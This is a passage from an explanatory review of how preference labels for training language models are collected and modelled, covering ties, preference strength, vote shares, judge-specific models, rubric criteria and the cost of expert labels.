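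Guo and colleagues trained two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, on sets of 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs. Ties, which were pairs with equal GPT-4 scores, made up between 0% and 30% of each set. GPT-4 Turbo then scored the trained assistants' answers to the MT-Bench questions out of 10:

| Ties in the training data | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, DPO | 6.46 | 6.35 | 6.20 | 6.14 |
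| Mistral, TODO | 6.74 | 6.62 | 6.41 | 6.24 |
| Llama, DPO | 6.69 | 6.52 | 6.73 | 6.71 |
| Llama, TODO | 6.74 | 6.67 | 6.91 | 6.69 |

TODO beat DPO in seven of the eight comparisons, but the ties don't seem to be the main reason. Mistral's score was highest with no ties in its training data and fell each time the researchers added more. TODO's advantage without ties must come from the extra margin α it requires on clear wins.

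The design also makes it hard to measure what the ties contributed. Every training set had 20,000 pairs, so the set with 30% ties had 6,000 fewer clear preferences than the set with none. To find out whether a developer with 14,000 clear pairs and 6,000 ties should discard the ties, the researchers would have to compare training on all 20,000 pairs with training on the clear pairs alone.

The evidence from human votes is more encouraging. On Chatbot Arena data, including 17% ties raised TODO's accuracy at predicting preferences from 76.8% to 78.5%, while DPO's fell from 77.5% to 76.3%. These differences are small. If the test had 1,500 pairs, as the UltraFeedback test did, each percentage would have a margin of error of about two points.

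None of this shows that the trained models can recognise a tie, because the 1,500 UltraFeedback test pairs all had a winner. With α set to 0.5, as in the main experiments, a tie is never the most likely of the three outcomes. Even when the two rewards are equal, each answer has a 38% chance of winning and a tie has only a 24% chance.

TODO also treats all tied answers as deserving equal rewards. This is reasonable for the two answers about Ninette de Valois, but less so for the surgery pair, where a physician may call a tie because each answer is better for a different reader.

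### Training on the strength of a preference

*ResponseRank* uses information about the strength of the preference in pairs that have a winner. It sorts a small group of these pairs from the strongest preference to the weakest, then trains the reward model to put the winner further ahead when the preference is stronger. Strength can be estimated from the share of judges who agreed, the strength a judge stated, or how quickly the judge decided.

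Suppose the judges split 4–0 on one pair and 3–1 on another, and the reward model gives the winning answers leads of s₁ and s₂. The training objective is to maximise

e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + 1) × e^(s₂) / (e^(s₂) + 1)

The first fraction is the probability of ranking the 4–0 pair first, and the second is the probability of ranking the 3–1 pair next. The 1 represents a pair with no lead, which belongs last, so training also pushes both leads above zero. If s₁ is 2 and s₂ is 1, the result is 0.49, and swapping them gives 0.22. A Bradley–Terry model would give the same result either way. If a group contains only one pair, the objective reduces to Bradley–Terry training.

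On MultiPref, agreement among the four judges was a useful sign of how strong a preference was. Using it raised the reward model's score on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points, and the model matched the final Bradley–Terry score with about 30% fewer pairs. Using the judges' own ratings of preferences as slight or clear raised the score by 0.6 points, which could easily be due to chance. Response time didn't help. The paper suggests this is because the judges also had to explain their choices, so a slow response might only mean a long explanation.

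Some of the improvement on MultiPref is unrelated to strength. Even random rankings did better there than the main Bradley–Terry model, apparently because the ranking task reduces overfitting. Random rankings did not help on RewardBench 2, so the 3.0-point gain there is better evidence that agreement carries useful information.

The 30% saving also depends on already having four verdicts per pair. Cutting 1,000 pairs to 700 reduces the verdicts from 4,000 to 2,800. For the same money, a developer could collect one verdict on each of 2,800 different pairs, and the experiments don't show which set would train the better model.

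*ResponseRank* does not handle ties, although the paper notes that they could serve as evidence of a small difference. It also treats a split vote as a weak preference, so it cannot distinguish two judges who strongly prefer A and two who strongly prefer B from four who can barely choose. The distributional model was built to capture this distinction.

### Can three votes describe a distribution?

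Instead of a majority label, a dataset could simply record each pair's vote shares. The obvious objection is that a few votes are a poor estimate of what experts in general would say. Three votes allow only ten combinations of the three labels. In the population of physicians that splits 45/20/35 between A, a tie and B, the combinations occur this often:

| Votes | Chance | Votes | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
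| A, A, A | 9% | A, tie, B | 19% |
| A, A, tie | 12% | Tie, tie, tie | 1% |
| A, A, B | 21% | Tie, tie, B | 4% |
| A, tie, tie | 5% | Tie, B, B | 7% |
| A, B, B | 17% | B, B, B | 4% |

Suppose 45% of physicians prefer answer A, 35% prefer answer B and 20% call a tie. A panel of three physicians chosen at random can split its votes in ten ways, none of them close to those shares. About half of such panels would have no tie votes, and 14% would be unanimous. A researcher would need about 95 physicians to estimate A's share to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence.

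The objection is therefore right about any one pair, and nobody should report a 2–1 vote as evidence that two-thirds of physicians prefer A. But a model trains on thousands of pairs, and the errors in their vote shares tend to cancel. Over many pairs like this one, the shares average 45% A, 20% tie and 35% B. Majority labels distort these shares. If researchers discard the panels without a majority, the remaining labels are 52% A, 13% tie and 35% B. If they then drop the ties, A wins 60% of the time, compared with 56% of the individual decisive verdicts. Collecting more pairs makes these figures more precise but doesn't correct the distortion.

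Small panels also cause trouble when researchers test how well a model finds divided pairs. Some of the pairs that Zhang and colleagues classed as agreed must be ones that would have split a larger panel, so even a perfect model would score below 1 on their AUROC test.

### Keeping each judge's labels

Vote shares show how many judges chose each answer but not which judges. If the dataset also identifies the judge behind each verdict, an analyst can look for judges who consistently differ from the rest. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why this matters with three answers to a programming question. One is correct but terse, one is polished but has a fatal bug, and one is incomplete. A coding expert has a 62% probability of preferring the correct answer to the polished one, while two general judges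 each have a 15% probability. Pooling the three judges gives a probability of 31%, so the buggy answer wins.

Their model gives judge k's preference for answer i over answer j as

log-odds = γ_k × (μ_i − μ_j) + u_k × (v_i − v_j)

Here μ is the score an answer gets from the judges as a group, and γ_k is how strongly judge k follows that shared opinion. The second part represents a lasting difference between judges, such as whether they notice bugs. In the example, the shared opinion contributes −1 to the expert's log-odds for the correct answer and the expert's own tendency adds 1.5, giving a total of 0.5, which corresponds to the 62%.

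The model still ranks the buggy answer first in its consensus. It separates the expert's view from the others, but someone has to know that this judge is the expert and decide that expertise should count.

Yu and colleagues compared the method with pooled Bradley–Terry rankings on several datasets. On Chatbot Arena data, it predicted 65% of held-out verdicts correctly, against 58% for pooling. On MT-Bench, the figures were 76% and 70%. The gains were larger for the most closely matched models. There, the method scored 68% against 57% on Chatbot Arena data and 74% against 62% on MT-Bench. The judges in the Chatbot Arena analysis include language models, which can supply far more verdicts than professionals can. Many professional studies couldn't use the method. When each expert compares only one pair, as in the study of AI-generated research ideas, the data can't show a lasting pattern in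 any expert's verdicts.

Zhang, Meng and colleagues, who proved that forced choice hides the tie share, also keep labels separate by judge. Their method, BayesJudge, estimates a probability of A, tie and B for every pair. Two numbers determine these probabilities, one for the preference between the answers (θ) and one for how likely a tie is (τ):

P(A), P(tie) and P(B) are proportional to e^θ, e^τ and e^(−θ)

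For example, if θ is 1 and τ is 0, the probabilities are 67% for A, 24% for a tie and 9% for B. BayesJudge also estimates an error matrix for each person, as Dawid and Skene did. It measures each LLM judge's tendency to favour the first or second position by showing the judge every pair in both orders.

The researchers tested BayesJudge on the older dataset of news summaries, with three experts, five crowdworkers and GPT-4o mini. They hid one person's labels at a time and predicted them from everyone else's:

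| Method | Correct predictions for experts | Correct predictions for crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 44.8% | 64.7% |
| BayesJudge | 65.3% | 42.3% |
| BayesJudge without the LLM judge | 43.7% | 68.9% |
| BayesJudge with only the LLM judge | 59.5% | 39.2% |

BayesJudge predicted the experts' labels much better than a majority vote did when it included GPT-4o mini as a judge, but slightly worse without it. Crowdworkers outnumbered experts on this panel, so neither method could recover the experts' views from the human labels alone. GPT-4o mini's judgments happened to resemble the experts' here, while those of the three models tested on MultiPref resembled the crowd's.

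BayesJudge's uncertainty about a pair rose with the disagreement among the eight people, with a rank correlation of 0.40. Some correlation was inevitable because their votes were part of its evidence. The researchers have not yet tested whether training on BayesJudge's probabilities produces a better model.

### Replacing one verdict with separate criteria

All these methods preserve how judges disagreed, but not what they disagreed about. Judges can record that by rating the answers on separate criteria. If two physicians agree that B is more complete and A is clearer, they can record both judgments without having to agree on a winner.

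*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) shows how this works on a large scale. For it, 182 professionals wrote 1,100 tasks in law and finance, each with 10 to 30 criteria. The lawyers had law degrees, and the finance experts had a master's degree, a professional qualification as a financial analyst or at least six years' experience. Each criterion covers one point that a grader can mark as met or not met, and has a weight from −10 to 10. Negative weights penalise faults, such as discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code.

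Other experts who reviewed the criteria endorsed 93.9% of them. To test whether experts also apply criteria in the same way, the researchers had two experts grade answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 101 tasks. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.589. If the experts had marked about half the criteria as met, they would have agreed on 79% of them and differed on three or four in a typical list of 17. Experts can therefore disagree even about questions designed to be objective, but a developer can see which criteria they disagree on.

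Agreement about individual criteria doesn't guarantee that the total score identifies the better answer. Yang and colleagues tested this in JudgmentBench with their lawyers. For each task, they ranked the three intended levels of quality twice, once by the lawyers' direct comparisons and once by the lawyers' rubric scores, then correlated each ranking with the intended one. A correlation of 1 means the ranking matches the intended order, and −1 means it is reversed. The correlation averaged 0.908 for direct comparisons and 0.150 for rubric scores.

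Pooling explains much of the high figure for comparisons. Each comparison was right about 67% of the time, but there were around 17 for each pair of levels on each task. If their errors were independent, a majority of 17 would be right about 93% of the time. The lawyers had much less to pool from the rubrics, because answers from different levels got the same score on about three-quarters of individual criteria.

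Comparisons may lose their advantage when the better answer is shorter. In the original data, the higher-level answer was longer in 99.3% of comparisons. In the follow-up that made the weaker answer longer, lawyers chose the "excellent" answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% on the original versions of the same pairs. The lawyers made only direct comparisons, so the result doesn't show whether rubric scores would have been less affected by length.

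PRBench's 0.589 measures whether two experts agree that an answer meets a requirement, while JudgmentBench's 0.908 measures whether many pooled judgments recover an order that the researchers built into the answers, so the two figures don't conflict. A developer could reasonably collect both kinds of label, using comparisons to find which answer lawyers prefer and criteria to find why. Yang and colleagues did not train models on either kind, so their results don't show which is the better training signal.

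### What the alternatives cost

JudgmentBench provides a rough price for expert labels. It used about 242 hours of lawyers' time, worth $48,500, or about $200 an hour. At the median times, a comparison costs about $6.40 and scoring one answer with a rubric costs about $15.80. The average costs would be higher because some evaluations took far longer than the median.

| Label | Raters | Approximate cost per 1,000 pairs | What a reader can learn from it |
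|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | One per pair | $6,400 | One expert's choice |
| Majority of three | Three per pair | $19,200 | The winner or a tie, without the margin |
| Vote shares from three | Three per pair | $19,200 | How the panel split, but not why |
| Labels kept for each judge | Three per pair, with each judge covering many pairs | $19,200, plus the cost of keeping the same judges | Which judges differ consistently |
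| BayesJudge | As above, plus an LLM judge | $19,200, plus two model calls per pair | Probabilities of A, tie and B, which depend on the model's assumptions |
| Separate criteria | One scorer per answer, plus experts to write and check the criteria | $31,600, plus the writing and checking | Which requirements each answer meets |

A developer with $19,200 could also buy single verdicts on 3,000 pairs. That covers more kinds of request, and on average single verdicts reflect expert opinion as faithfully as vote shares do. But they can't show that two experts disagreed about a pair. Once three experts have voted, publishing all three verdicts costs no more than publishing the majority label, and anyone who prefers the majority label can still calculate it.
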